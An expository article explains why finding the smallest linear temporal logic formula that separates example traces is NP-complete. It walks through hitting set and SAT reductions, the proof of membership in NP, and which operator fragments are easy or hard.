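# The computational hardness of learning the smallest temporal logic formula from example traces

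## Traces, formulas and the learning problem

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how events must follow one another in time. Its formulas express requirements such as "the robot eventually reaches the door" or "the two trains never occupy the same track", and a computer can check them against a record of what happened. Pnueli introduced the logic to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) as a way to prove programs correct, including programs that should never halt, such as operating systems. He reduced program correctness to invariance, meaning that a property holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, meaning that whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows. Engineers now routinely use LTL to verify systems, and roboticists use it to plan motion and specify tasks.

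These uses start with a known formula. In the learning problem, someone instead has examples of correct and incorrect executions and wants a formula, preferably a small one, that distinguishes them. Finding the smallest such formula is NP-complete even for very small fragments of the logic, so very probably no algorithm can do it quickly on every input.

### Traces and formulas

A trace is a sequence of observations over time. Each step records which atomic propositions hold. An atomic proposition is a basic fact that a formula can mention. A kitchen robot might use three, *fetch* (the robot picks up a cup), *fill* (it pours water) and *spill*. Papers on complexity usually simplify this by letting exactly one proposition hold at each step, so that a trace becomes a word over an alphabet, such as aab.

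Formulas combine atomic propositions with the Boolean connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) and with four temporal operators. At a given step of a finite trace:

- X φ ("next") holds if there is a next step and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.

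A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. The operators F and G are redundant, since F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ.

Suppose the robot should fetch a cup, then fill it, and never spill. As a formula:

F(fetch ∧ F fill) ∧ G ¬spill

Trace A records a robot picking up a cup and then pouring, in four steps: idle, fetch, fill, idle. In trace B the robot pours before picking up the cup: idle, fill, fetch, idle. To check a formula against a trace, we start with the formula's innermost parts and work outward, recording whether each part holds (1) or fails (0) at each step.

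| Part of the formula | Trace A, steps 1–4 | Trace B, steps 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| fetch | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| fill | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| F fill | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| fetch ∧ F fill | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| F(fetch ∧ F fill) | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| G ¬spill | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| whole formula | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

The last row starts with 1 for trace A and with 0 for trace B, so A satisfies the formula and B violates it. Both traces contain the same events in a different order. If the robot had spilled at the last step of trace A, G ¬spill would fail at every step, and the whole formula would fail too. The until operator can also express the order. The formula ¬fill U fetch means that the robot pours nothing before it has picked up a cup. It holds on A and fails on B, where the robot pours at step 2 and picks up the cup at step 3.

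The definitions above are those of LTLf, the finite-trace version of the logic. LTL proper has the same syntax but interprets it over infinite traces, which changes the meaning of some formulas. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that φ holds at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi pointed out in 2013 in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. A year later, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali gave a formula that has infinite models but no finite ones. The formula requires that *a* occurs at some point, that every *a* is followed by a *b*, that every *b* is followed by an *a*, and that the two never occur at the same step. The infinite trace *abab…* satisfies it, but no finite trace can, because the last *a* or *b* would have nothing after it. Most of the work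 on learning discussed below uses finite traces.

### Samples, size and the smallest formula

A sample consists of a finite set P of positive traces and a finite set N of negative ones. A formula separates the sample if every trace in P satisfies it and no trace in N does. In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) state the learning problem as a search for a separating formula of minimal size, given P and N.

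There are two conventions for size. One counts the nodes of the syntax tree, so that every occurrence of an operator or a proposition adds one. F(a ∧ F b) then has size 5, and the cup formula has size 9. The other counts distinct subformulas, so that a part which occurs twice costs only once. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, use the second count and illustrate it with

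(p U G q) ∨ (F G q)

Its tree has eight nodes, but G q appears twice, so there are only six distinct subformulas: q, G q, p, the until, the F and the whole formula. Counting nodes and counting distinct subformulas can rank two formulas differently, so a result about minimal formulas under one measure does not automatically hold under the other. Here "size" means the number of tree nodes unless the text says otherwise.

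Complexity theory usually studies problems with a yes-or-no answer. The decision version of the search problem is to determine, given a sample and a number k, whether a separating formula of size at most k exists. A method that finds a minimal formula also solves this problem, because one only has to compare the formula's size with k. The search is therefore at least as hard as the decision problem.

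Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, give a small instance. Let P = {ab} and N = {aab}. For k = 1 the answer is no, because the only candidates are the single letters a and b. Both words begin with a, so a holds on both and b holds on neither. For k = 2 the answer is yes, because X b holds when the second letter is b, which is true of ab but not of aab.

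Without a limit on the formula's size, the learning problem is trivial, as Neider and Gavran observe. For each pair of a positive and a negative trace, one can use a chain of X operators to reach the first step at which they differ and describe the positive trace there. Joining the descriptions for each positive trace with "and", then joining the results with "or", gives a formula that separates the sample. But with 100 positive and 100 negative traces, this formula has 10,000 pieces and only lists the differences between these particular traces. A new, correct trace in which the robot fetches the cup one step later may well violate it. In machine learning terms, the formula overfits. A small formula cannot list all these differences, so it has to pick out something that the positive traces share. Neider and Gavran also believe, without presenting measurements, that people find small formulas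 easier to read.

(The recipe assumes infinite traces. Among finite ones, a trace may be the beginning of another, and then the formula has to say where the trace ends, which takes negation. Mascle and colleagues, who mostly study formulas without negation, prove that any such formula that holds on the word a also holds on aa. With negation, ¬X a separates the two.)

The smallest formula can still fail to describe the task. For the two traces in the table, the smallest separating formula is X fetch, of size 2, which means only that the robot picks up the cup at step two. The smallest formula can only be as informative as the sample, so ruling out accidents of timing requires further traces in which the robot fetches the cup earlier or later.

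### P, NP and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. This is the usual mathematical criterion for "fast". Trying every formula in turn is not fast in this sense. Mascle and colleagues calculate that an alphabet of two letters allows up to 28^k formulas of size at most k, which is about 300 trillion for k = 10.

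The class P (distinct from the set P of positive traces) contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In Sudoku, for example, filling the grid can take a long time, but checking a full grid is quick. For the learning problem, the certificate is the formula, and checking it means filling in a table like the one above for every trace in the sample. The proof of membership in NP has to show that the formula is short enough for this check to run in polynomial time.

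A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. B is then at least as hard as A, because a fast algorithm for B would give a fast one for A by translating the instance and solving the result. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one known NP-hard problem to it.

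A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ. In late November 2026, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported talk of unpublished AI results in mathematics in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. P versus NP nevertheless remained a major unsolved question, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Hardness results are therefore stated with the condition "unless P = NP". They also concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness rules out an algorithm that is fast on every sample, but it does not determine how long the samples that people actually collect will take.

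### The precedent: learning automata

The same question has been studied for longer with automata. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a word letter by letter, moves from state to state by fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the word depending on the state it ends in. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA that accepts one given set of words and rejects another is NP-hard.

*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) reviews a later reduction by Zhang that makes the reason easy to see. The reduction starts from graph colouring, the NP-complete problem of giving each vertex of a graph one of K colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Every vertex and every edge becomes a letter. For each edge e between vertices u and v, the sample includes ue as a word the automaton must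 accept and ve as a word it must reject. If u and v led to the same state, reading e from there would give the same result for both words, so u and v must lead to different states. The state that a vertex leads to serves as its colour. With a few more words in the sample to fix the details, an automaton with K + 1 states exists exactly when K colours suffice.

Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) noticed in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* that Gold's proof of his theorem concerns Mealy machines, which produce an output on each transition and can be more compact than DFAs. They found errors in two published adaptations of the proof to DFAs over a two-letter alphabet and supplied a correct proof for that case.

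Finding even a nearly smallest consistent automaton is hard. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1993) shows that, unless P = NP, there is no constant k for which a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent automaton with fewer than opt^k states, where opt is the number of states in the smallest one. This holds even over two letters. It rules out a general guarantee of opt², which would allow 400 states where 20 suffice. Pitt and Warmuth also warn against building an automaton that accepts exactly the positive words and then shrinking it. Shrinking an automaton without changing what it accepts is easy, but a far smaller automaton may exist that also accepts words outside the sample. This method fails because, like the catalogue formula, it memorises the positive examples.

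The difficulty of the problem depends on which words the sample contains. If it labels every word up to some length, an algorithm of Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time. Angluin showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again once even a small fraction of those words is missing. Other restrictions on the sample may not help. Dumitru and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete even when the sample consists of all the prefixes of one binary string, which is what an observer sees when watching a single run of a machine.

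These results for automata do not settle how hard it is to learn temporal logic formulas. Automata can express properties that LTLf cannot, such as a trace having an even number of steps, and the size of a formula is a different measure from the number of states in an automaton. Mascle and colleagues describe the switch from automata to formulas as one way around the old hardness results, since the syntax of a logic gives the search more structure. For some years it was unclear whether the switch made the problem easier. In a January 2019 talk, *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider showed that the yes-or-no problem is in NP, but listed its NP-hardness as unknown, though strongly suspected. In 2021, Fijalkow and Lagarde proved NP-hardness for several small fragments of the logic.

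## Why finding the smallest formula is NP-complete

Mascle and colleagues prove that the learning problem is NP-hard by a reduction from hitting set, another NP-hard problem. Two versions of the reduction are short enough to carry out on an example. In both, a small formula can mention only a few propositions, and the hard part is choosing which ones.

### The hitting set problem

An instance of hitting set consists of sets T1, …, Tn of numbers from 1 to m, and a number k. The problem is to decide whether some set H of at most k numbers shares an element with each of these sets. It is one of the 21 problems that Karp proved NP-complete in 1972.

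Take m = 3 and two sets:

T1 = {2, 3} and T2 = {1, 3}

The number 3 belongs to both, so {3} is a hitting set of size 1. The set {1, 2} also hits both but is twice as large. The smallest hitting set is easy to find with three numbers, but with 100 there are about 10^30 possible choices of H. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest hitting set in every case.

### Formulas with "eventually" and "or"

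The first reduction concerns formulas that may use F and ∨. It needs one letter ai for each number i, and a filler letter b. Each set becomes a positive trace of length m, with ai at position i if i belongs to the set and b there otherwise. The only negative trace consists entirely of b's. The example turns into this sample:

- positive trace for T1: b a2 a3
- positive trace for T2: a1 b a3
- negative trace: b b b

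The formula F a3, of size 2, separates the positive traces from the negative one. So does F(a1 ∨ a2), of size 4, which corresponds to the larger hitting set {1, 2}. In general, a hitting set H with k numbers gives a formula with k letters, k − 1 occurrences of ∨ and one F, so its size is 2k. The formula holds on every positive trace because H shares a number with every set, and it fails on the negative trace because that trace contains none of the letters ai.

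The reduction also has to work in reverse. Any separating formula with at most 2k nodes must yield a hitting set of size at most k. The formula may contain G, X and ∧ in any arrangement, so it need not have a form like F(a1 ∨ a2).

A formula with L letters needs at least L − 1 binary operators to join them, so it has at least 2L − 1 nodes. The size limit of 2k nodes therefore allows at most k letters. Let H be the set of numbers i for which ai appears in the formula. Then H has at most k elements, and it remains to show that H hits every set.

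Suppose H missed T1, so that the formula contained neither a2 nor a3. Compare the positive trace b a2 a3 with the negative trace b b b. They agree at position 1. At positions 2 and 3, the positive trace has only a2 and a3, so every letter in the formula is false there, while b is true on the negative trace. Moving from the positive trace to the negative one can therefore turn letters of the formula from false to true, but never from true to false. The operators F, G, X, ∧ and ∨ preserve this, because none of them becomes false when its parts become true. So if the formula holds on b a2 a3, it also holds on b b b and does not separate the sample. The same argument applies to every other set, so H hits them all.

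This proof covers every fragment made up of F, ∨ and any subset of G, X and ∧. The extra operators allow more formulas, but none that separate the sample with fewer letters. The proof would fail if negation were allowed. The formula F ¬b has size 3 and separates every sample that the reduction can produce, because each positive trace contains a letter other than b.

### Formulas with "eventually" and "and"

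With ∧ in place of ∨, a formula can demand several events but cannot offer alternatives. The typical formula of this fragment is the subword formula

F(x1 ∧ F(x2 ∧ … ∧ F xr))

which requires the letters x1 to xr to occur in this order, with anything in between. Mascle and colleagues call it a "fattern", a pattern with an F. It has r letters, r occurrences of F and r − 1 occurrences of ∧, so its size is 3r − 1. (Since "eventually" includes the present step, one step can serve for two equal letters in a row: F(b ∧ F b) already holds on the one-letter trace b. The traces below never repeat a letter, so this makes no difference.)

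The alphabet now consists of the numbers 0 to m. There is a single positive trace, which lists all of them in order. Each set becomes a negative trace, which starts with 0 and then lists the numbers that are *not* in the set, also in order. For the example, this gives:

- positive trace: 0 1 2 3
- negative trace for T1: 0 1
- negative trace for T2: 0 2

For example, a robot completed a task once, in four steps, and failed twice. The first failed run omitted steps 2 and 3 (the set T1), and the second omitted steps 1 and 3 (the set T2). A separating formula has to contain at least one step from each set. Step 3 is in both, so F 3 is enough.

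Listing the k numbers of any hitting set in increasing order gives a separating subword formula of size 3k − 1. The positive trace contains every number in order, so it satisfies the formula. Each negative trace omits the numbers in its corresponding set, at least one of which is in the hitting set, so it violates the formula.

| Hitting set | Formula with F and ∨ | Size (2k) | Formula with F and ∧ | Size (3k − 1) |
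|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3} | F a3 | 2 | F 3 | 2 |
| {1, 2} | F(a1 ∨ a2) | 4 | F(1 ∧ F 2) | 5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | F(a1 ∨ a2 ∨ a3) | 6 | F(1 ∧ F(2 ∧ F 3)) | 8 |

The reverse direction is harder to prove, because a formula built from F and ∧ need not be a subword formula. For instance, F 1 ∧ F 2 requires both numbers to appear, in any order. Mascle and colleagues prove that with a single positive trace, any separating formula built from F and ∧ can be replaced by a subword formula that is no larger, possibly without the F at the front.

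For example, if the positive trace satisfies F a ∧ F b, then a and b both occur in it, say with a first, so it also satisfies F(a ∧ F b). This new formula implies the old one, so the negative traces, which violate the old one, violate it too. Both formulas have size 5. For a larger formula, one marks the positions where the positive trace satisfies its parts and writes the subword formula for the marked letters, read from left to right. This does not increase the size, because joining two subword formulas with r and s letters by ∧ takes (3r − 1) + (3s − 1) + 1 = 3(r + s) − 1 nodes, the size of one subword formula with r + s letters.

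Every trace in the reduction starts with 0 because a formula without the F at the front can test the first letter directly, as in 0 ∧ F 3. Testing for a letter that all traces share doesn't help separate them, so F 3 works just as well. If the traces started with 1 instead, the single-node formula 1 would test for the number 1 with fewer nodes than F 1, and the sizes would no longer match.

Any separating formula of size at most 3k − 1 yields a subword formula with at most k letters. All the traces list their numbers in increasing order, so a negative trace can violate this formula only by lacking one of its letters. The missing letter belongs to the set corresponding to that trace. The letters of the formula therefore form a hitting set of size at most k, which completes the proof.

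The problem is hard even with one positive trace, so the difficulty does not depend on reconciling many positive traces. In this reduction, the number of negative traces grows instead. The reduction with ∨ reverses the roles, using many positive traces and one negative trace.

The order of events does not add to the difficulty either, because every trace in the second reduction lists its events in the same order. A learner who knew that order in advance would still have to decide which events to mention. That choice can be hard only if there are many events to choose from, and both reductions use an alphabet that grows with the instance. With longer proofs, Mascle and colleagues also show hardness for some fragments over alphabets of two or three letters. Because of the second reduction, known limits on approximating hitting set also apply to the learning problem.

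### Why the problem is in NP

The other half of the proof must show that every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The obvious certificate is the formula itself. The algorithm checks it by computing the truth value of each part of the formula at each position of each trace, in time proportional to both the size of the formula and the total length of the traces.

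A certificate's length must be polynomial in the length of the input, which contains the bound k as a number. Writing 1024 in binary takes only 11 digits, but a formula of size 1024 has 1,024 nodes. If the smallest formula separating some small sample were exponentially larger than the input, there might be no certificate short enough to check in polynomial time. Fijalkow and Lagarde pointed out this gap in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021), the paper that began the study of the problem's complexity.

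One way to avoid the issue is to write k in unary, as a row of k strokes. The input is then at least as long as the formula, so membership in NP is immediate. The hardness proofs still hold because their size bounds, 2k and 3k − 1, are at most about three times the number of elements in the hitting set instance, which is short even in unary.

Mascle and colleagues keep the binary convention and prove that all 32 fragments built from F, G, X, ∧ and ∨ have the *short formula property*. A fragment has this property if, whenever one of its formulas separates a sample, so does one whose size is polynomial in the total length of the traces and the size of the alphabet. If k exceeds that polynomial, one can lower it to the polynomial without changing the answer and use a formula within the new bound as the certificate.

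When G, X, ∧ and ∨ are all available, the proof simply spells out the positive traces. For the trace aab, the formula is

a ∧ X a ∧ X X G b

This formula requires an a now, an a at the next step, and b from the third step onwards. The traces that satisfy it are aab, aabb, aabbb and so on. The full formula joins one such formula for each positive trace with ∨. Reaching position t takes t − 1 copies of X, so a trace of length ℓ needs on the order of ℓ² nodes, and n traces need on the order of nℓ². For 100 positive traces of length 10, the full formula has 6,599 nodes. Nesting the X operators, as in a ∧ X(a ∧ X G b), would make it shorter, but the proof only requires its size to be polynomial.

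This formula fails to separate the sample only if some negative trace is a positive trace followed by extra copies of its last letter, such as aabb when aab is positive. In that case no formula of the logic separates the sample, because a formula without negation that holds on a trace still holds when the last letter is repeated.

Smaller fragments lack some of these operators and need other constructions. With F, ∧ and ∨ but not X, the proof finds a formula for each pair of a positive and a negative trace, either the subword formula of the whole positive trace or just its first letter. It then joins these into one formula whose size is on the order of n²ℓ. Without ∨, the positive traces cannot be treated separately, so the proof starts from any separating formula, however large, and extracts a small consequence of it that is violated by each negative trace in turn. Joining these consequences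 with ∧ gives a separating formula with fewer than nℓ(ℓ + 3) nodes. Without ∧, the proof reverses the argument and starts from the positive traces, and the bound is n(7ℓ³ + 2). For 100 positive and 100 negative traces of length 10, these two bounds are 13,000 and about 700,000 nodes. For the fragment with only X and ∧, Fijalkow and Lagarde had already shown that if any formula separates the sample, one with at most 3ℓ − 2 nodes does, however many traces there are.

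The short formula property also limits how long brute force takes. Trying every formula up to size k takes time exponential in k, which is doubly exponential in the number of digits of k. Once k is at most polynomial in the size of the input, the search takes only singly exponential time. This is still far too slow for large formulas, but it is no more than one would expect for a problem in NP.

Mascle and colleagues leave out the until operator and list the logic with until as an open problem. For the full set of operators and a large alphabet, both halves of the argument appear to hold when until is added. Like the other operators, until never becomes false when its parts become true, and it cannot detect a repeated last letter. Fragments with until but without ∨ look less tractable. In *Reverse Engineering of Temporal Queries Mediated by LTL Ontologies*, Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2023)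 studied one such fragment, which has ∧ and until but no until nested on the left-hand side of another. For a bounded number of positive examples, they can decide in polynomial time whether a separating formula exists, but the smallest one they know how to construct can be exponentially large.

### Finding a formula and finding the smallest one

Finding *some* separating formula is usually easy. With G, X, ∧ and ∨, one can write down the spelled-out formula and test it in polynomial time, so the problem is NP-hard only because the formula must be small.

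The second reduction illustrates the difference. To separate 0123 from 01 and 02, one can rule out the negative traces one at a time. F 2 rules out 01, which lacks 2, and F 1 rules out 02, which lacks 1. The formula F 2 ∧ F 1, of size 5, then separates the sample, and this method works for any number of negative traces in this reduction. However, it doesn't check whether one letter could rule out several negative traces at once, as 3 does here. Looking for such shared letters saves nodes, but it is the hitting set problem.

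There is an important exception. Dealing with negative traces one at a time relies on ∧. Doing the same with positive traces requires ∨, since each positive trace then gets its own alternative. Fortin and colleagues, who want to recover database queries from examples of their answers, deliberately exclude ∨ because it lets a query overfit by listing the positive examples. They show that with only F and ∧, and no limit on the number of positive examples, it is already NP-complete to decide whether *any* separating formula exists. All the positive examples then have to share a sequence of events that a given negative example lacks, and finding such a common sequence is hard when there are many examples. If the number of positive examples stays below a fixed limit, the existence question is solvable in polynomial time again. (Their "eventually" means strictly later, and several propositions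 may hold at the same step.)

The exception matters for anyone who bans ∨ to make a learner generalise, because the ban rules out the formula that memorises the sample, and that formula makes it easy to decide whether a consistent formula exists.

### An independent proof from SAT

The hitting set reductions do not cover negation. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2023) gave the first hardness proof for full LTL, with negation and until, independently of the work by Mascle and colleagues. Its setting differs in that traces are infinite, any set of propositions can hold at a step, size is the number of distinct subformulas, and the bound is written in unary, which makes membership in NP immediate.

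They start from 3-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem (SAT). An instance is a list of clauses, each of which offers up to three alternatives, and the question is whether one can make every clause true by setting each variable to true or false. Their example has three variables:

x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ ¬x1) ∧ (¬x2 ∨ x3)

For each variable xi, the reduction introduces two propositions, pi for "xi is true" and qi for "xi is false". Each clause becomes a positive trace that repeats the same set of propositions forever: {p1} for the first clause, {q1, p2, q3} for the second and {q2, p3} for the third. Each variable also adds a positive trace that repeats {pi, qi}. No proposition ever holds on the single negative trace. The size bound for m variables is 2m − 1, which is 5 in the example.

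A satisfying assignment gives a separating formula directly. Setting all three variables to true satisfies every clause, so the corresponding formula p1 ∨ p2 ∨ p3 holds on every clause trace. This formula has five subformulas.

As before, the hard part is showing that any small separating formula leads back to a solution. These traces never change over time, so X φ, F φ and G φ have the same truth value as φ, and φ U ψ has the same value as ψ. One can therefore remove the temporal operators without making the formula larger. For each variable, the trace {pi, qi} differs from the negative trace only in pi and qi, so the formula has to mention at least one of the two. Mentioning m propositions and connecting them uses all 2m − 1 allowed subformulas, leaving none for a negation or for mentioning both pi and qi.

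The formula may still use connectives other than ∨. In the example, (p1 ⇔ p2) ⇒ p3 also separates the sample within the bound, but it is not obvious which assignment it represents. Most of the proof shows that every formula that separates the sample within the bound implies a disjunction, with one proposition per variable, that also separates the sample. This disjunction gives the assignment.

The shortcut F ¬b, which breaks the first hitting set reduction, is not available here because the negative trace contains no letter that one could negate to express "something else happens".

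In *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) called their earlier SAT proof "quite convoluted" and replaced it with reductions from hitting set, adapted from those of Mascle and colleagues. A hitting set is only a set of numbers, so it is enough to look at which propositions a formula mentions, and the connectives matter much less.

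## Which operators make the problem hard

The hitting set reductions above turn every number into a letter, so their alphabets grow with the instance. But a robot's vocabulary usually stays the same however many runs it records. Mascle and colleagues therefore also studied fixed alphabets, and classified all 32 negation-free fragments built from F, G, X, ∧ and ∨. The learning problem is NP-complete for every fragment that contains {X, ∧}, {X, ∨}, {F, ∧} or {G, ∨}, even with only two or three letters. For the remaining fragments, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal formula.

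| Temporal operators | No connective | ∧ only | ∨ only | ∧ and ∨ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | P | P | P | P |
| F | P | NP-complete (3) | P for a fixed alphabet, otherwise NP-complete | NP-complete (3) |
| G | P | P | NP-complete (3) | NP-complete (3) |
| F and G | P | NP-complete (3) | NP-complete (3) | NP-complete (3) |
| X, alone or with F, G or both | P | NP-complete (2) | NP-complete (2) | NP-complete (2) |

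The numbers in brackets are alphabet sizes for which the hardness proofs work. The last row covers four sets of temporal operators, which give 16 fragments. With a fixed alphabet, 13 fragments are easy and 19 are hard. If the alphabet is part of the input, only {F, ∨} changes, from easy to hard.

### Why some fragments are easy

A formula that uses only F, G and X contains a single letter, because it has no binary operator to join two. A string of temporal operators comes before the letter, and most of them are redundant. F F a means the same as F a, and G G a the same as G a. Any mixture of F and G, such as F G a or G F a, means that the trace ends in a. X can move to the front, since F X a is equivalent to X F a, and G X a never holds on a finite trace because the last step has no successor. This leaves four shapes, a, F a, G a and F G a, each with some number of X's in front. With 20 letters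 and traces of length 100, there are 8,000 such formulas. An algorithm can try them in order of size and stop at the first that separates the sample.

The fragment {G, ∧} is even simpler. Exactly one letter holds at each step, so a ∧ b is never true, and neither is G a ∧ G b. Every formula that can be true is equivalent to a or G a for some letter a. In contrast, {G, ∨} is one of the hard pairs. G(a ∨ b) allows any mixture of a's and b's, and G(a ∨ G b) holds exactly when no a comes after a b. With deeper nesting, such formulas can describe the shape of a whole trace.

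For {F, ∨}, the difficulty depends on whether the alphabet is fixed. Since F(a ∨ b) is equivalent to F a ∨ F b, every formula is equivalent to a disjunction of terms of the form a or F a. Three letters give six terms and at most 64 disjunctions, while twenty letters give about a trillion disjunctions. For a fixed alphabet this number is constant, so the fragment counts as easy, even though checking a trillion disjunctions would be slow in practice. If the alphabet grows with the input, choosing the terms becomes the hitting set problem.

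{F, ∨} and {G, ∧} are not equally hard, even though negating a formula exchanges F with G and ∧ with ∨. Negation also turns the letter a into ¬a, which these fragments lack. If {G, ∧} included negated letters, it would contain G ¬a ∧ G ¬b, which means that neither letter ever occurs. This formula does not collapse, so the easy algorithm for {G, ∧} would no longer work.

### Two letters suffice with "next"

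With X, a position in the trace can take over the role of a letter. Take the sets T1 = {2, 3} and T2 = {1, 3} again. Each set becomes a negative trace with b at the positions in the set and a elsewhere, followed by one more a:

- positive trace: aaaa
- negative trace for T1: abba
- negative trace for T2: baba
- additional negative trace: aaab

A formula built from X and ∧ can only require particular letters at particular positions, and here every required letter must be a, because the positive trace contains only a's. The formula must require an a at position 2 or 3 to reject abba, and at position 1 or 3 to reject baba. The required positions among the first three therefore form a hitting set for {2, 3} and {1, 3}. The hitting set {3} gives X X(a ∧ X a), of size 6, and {1, 2} gives a ∧ X(a ∧ X X a), of size 8.

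The additional trace aaab forces every separating formula to test position 4 as well, so every such formula needs at least three X's. Each number in the hitting set then adds two nodes (one letter and one ∧). Without this trace, a formula could save nodes by testing only early positions, and its size would no longer measure the size of the hitting set.

This works for {X, ∧}, but fails as soon as G is available, since G a has size 2 and separates every such sample. Mascle and colleagues repair the reduction by lengthening the traces until F and G are useless. For traces of length ℓ, the formula that spells out the whole positive trace has size M = 3ℓ − 2, so a minimal formula is never larger than M. They first add M copies of a to each trace. In the example M is 10, so each trace now has 14 letters. They then join the four padded traces, with the positive one first, into a word z of 56 letters.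 The new positive trace is z repeated M + 1 = 11 times. Each new negative trace is the tail of the new positive trace that starts where the corresponding padded negative trace begins in the first copy of z.

If G φ holds on the new positive trace, then φ holds at every position, including every position of the tails, so G φ also holds on every negative trace. If F φ holds on the positive trace, then φ holds somewhere in the 11 copies of z. Mascle and colleagues show that a formula of size at most N has the same truth value whether a trace ends in N or in N + 1 copies of the same word. Since φ is small, it therefore also holds somewhere in the last ten copies, which every negative trace contains. The same reasoning applies when X operators precede the F or the G.

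Any part of the formula that starts with F or G and holds on the positive trace therefore also holds on the negative traces, so it does not help separate the positive trace from the negative ones. The proof replaces these parts with "true" or "false" and simplifies. It can then remove each ∨ by keeping one alternative that the positive trace satisfies, which is enough because there is only one positive trace. The remaining formula uses X and ∧ and depends on the first few letters, where the new traces agree with the old ones. The smallest separating formula still has size 6, although the positive trace has grown from 4 letters to 616.

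Swapping the positive and negative traces gives the corresponding proof for {X, ∨}. Together, the two proofs cover all twelve fragments that contain X and at least one connective.

### Blocks of ab without "next"

Without X, a formula cannot refer to a specific position or detect consecutive repetitions of a letter. For example, no formula built from F, G, ∧ and ∨ distinguishes ab from aab or abbb. Such formulas can distinguish traces only by their sequence of letter changes, which over two letters is determined by the first letter and the number of changes. Mascle and colleagues therefore use long alternations of a and b, divided into blocks by a third letter c.

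There is one block for each number from 1 to m. In the single positive trace, every block consists of M + 1 copies of ab. The negative trace for a set has only M copies in the blocks whose numbers belong to the set. With m = 3, M = 11 and the same two sets as before, the sample is:

- positive trace: c (ab)¹² c (ab)¹² c (ab)¹² c
- negative trace for T1 = {2, 3}: c (ab)¹² c (ab)¹¹ c (ab)¹¹ c
- negative trace for T2 = {1, 3}: c (ab)¹¹ c (ab)¹² c (ab)¹¹ c

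A formula has to check a block letter by letter to detect that one of the block's twelve copies of ab is missing. Each letter adds about three nodes to a subword formula, so a small formula checks as few blocks as possible, but these must include a shortened block from every negative trace.

The hitting set {3} gives the subword formula for

c ab c ab c (ab)¹² c

The formula and all three traces each contain exactly four c's, so each c in the formula has to match the corresponding c in the trace. The third block must then contain twelve copies of ab in order. The positive trace has them, but both negative traces have only eleven. The formula contains 32 letters, so its size is 3 · 32 − 1 = 95.

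For a hitting set with k numbers, the same recipe gives a formula of size 6kM + 9m + 2. Each block that the formula reads in full adds 6M nodes, here 66, and the remaining 29 nodes keep track of the blocks. The formula isn't always minimal. In the example, a single a could replace ab in the first two blocks, which would save six nodes.

The proof requires only a gap in minimum formula size between instances with a hitting set of size k and those without one, not the exact minimum. Mascle and colleagues show that if the smallest hitting set has k elements, every separating formula has at least 6(M − 1)k nodes. With M = 11, if hitting every set takes two numbers, as with {1, 2} and {3}, the formula has at least 120 nodes. A learner that can decide whether a formula of size at most 95 exists can therefore decide whether one number hits all the sets. Setting M = 3m + 2 guarantees such a gap for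 every k below m.

For fragments without G, this lower bound has a short proof. Since there is only one positive trace, it is enough to consider subword formulas, as in the reduction with a large alphabet. Suppose that such a formula has at most 21 letters to match inside some block. Without superfluous repetitions, these letters alternate between a and b. Any alternating word of at most 21 letters fits into (ab)¹¹, which has 22, so the letters still match when the block is shortened. A formula that rejects a negative trace must therefore have at least 22 letters to match in one of that trace's shortened blocks. The blocks with at least 22 letters thus form a hitting set, and if the smallest hitting set has two elements, the formula has at least 44 letters and 130 nodes.

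If G is available, a small formula may have a very different form, and the proof becomes much longer. It compares a suffix of the positive trace with a suffix of a negative one, for instance abab and ab, each followed by further blocks. An induction over the structure of the formula shows that there are only two ways to tell them apart. One is to read the rest of the current block, which takes about three nodes per letter, and the other is to deal with a hitting set among the later blocks. The bound is a little weaker, 120 where the short proof gives 130, but it also holds for formulas with negated letters. These fragments therefore stay hard when negation is added, whereas the formula F ¬b breaks the large-alphabet reduction for {F, ∨}.

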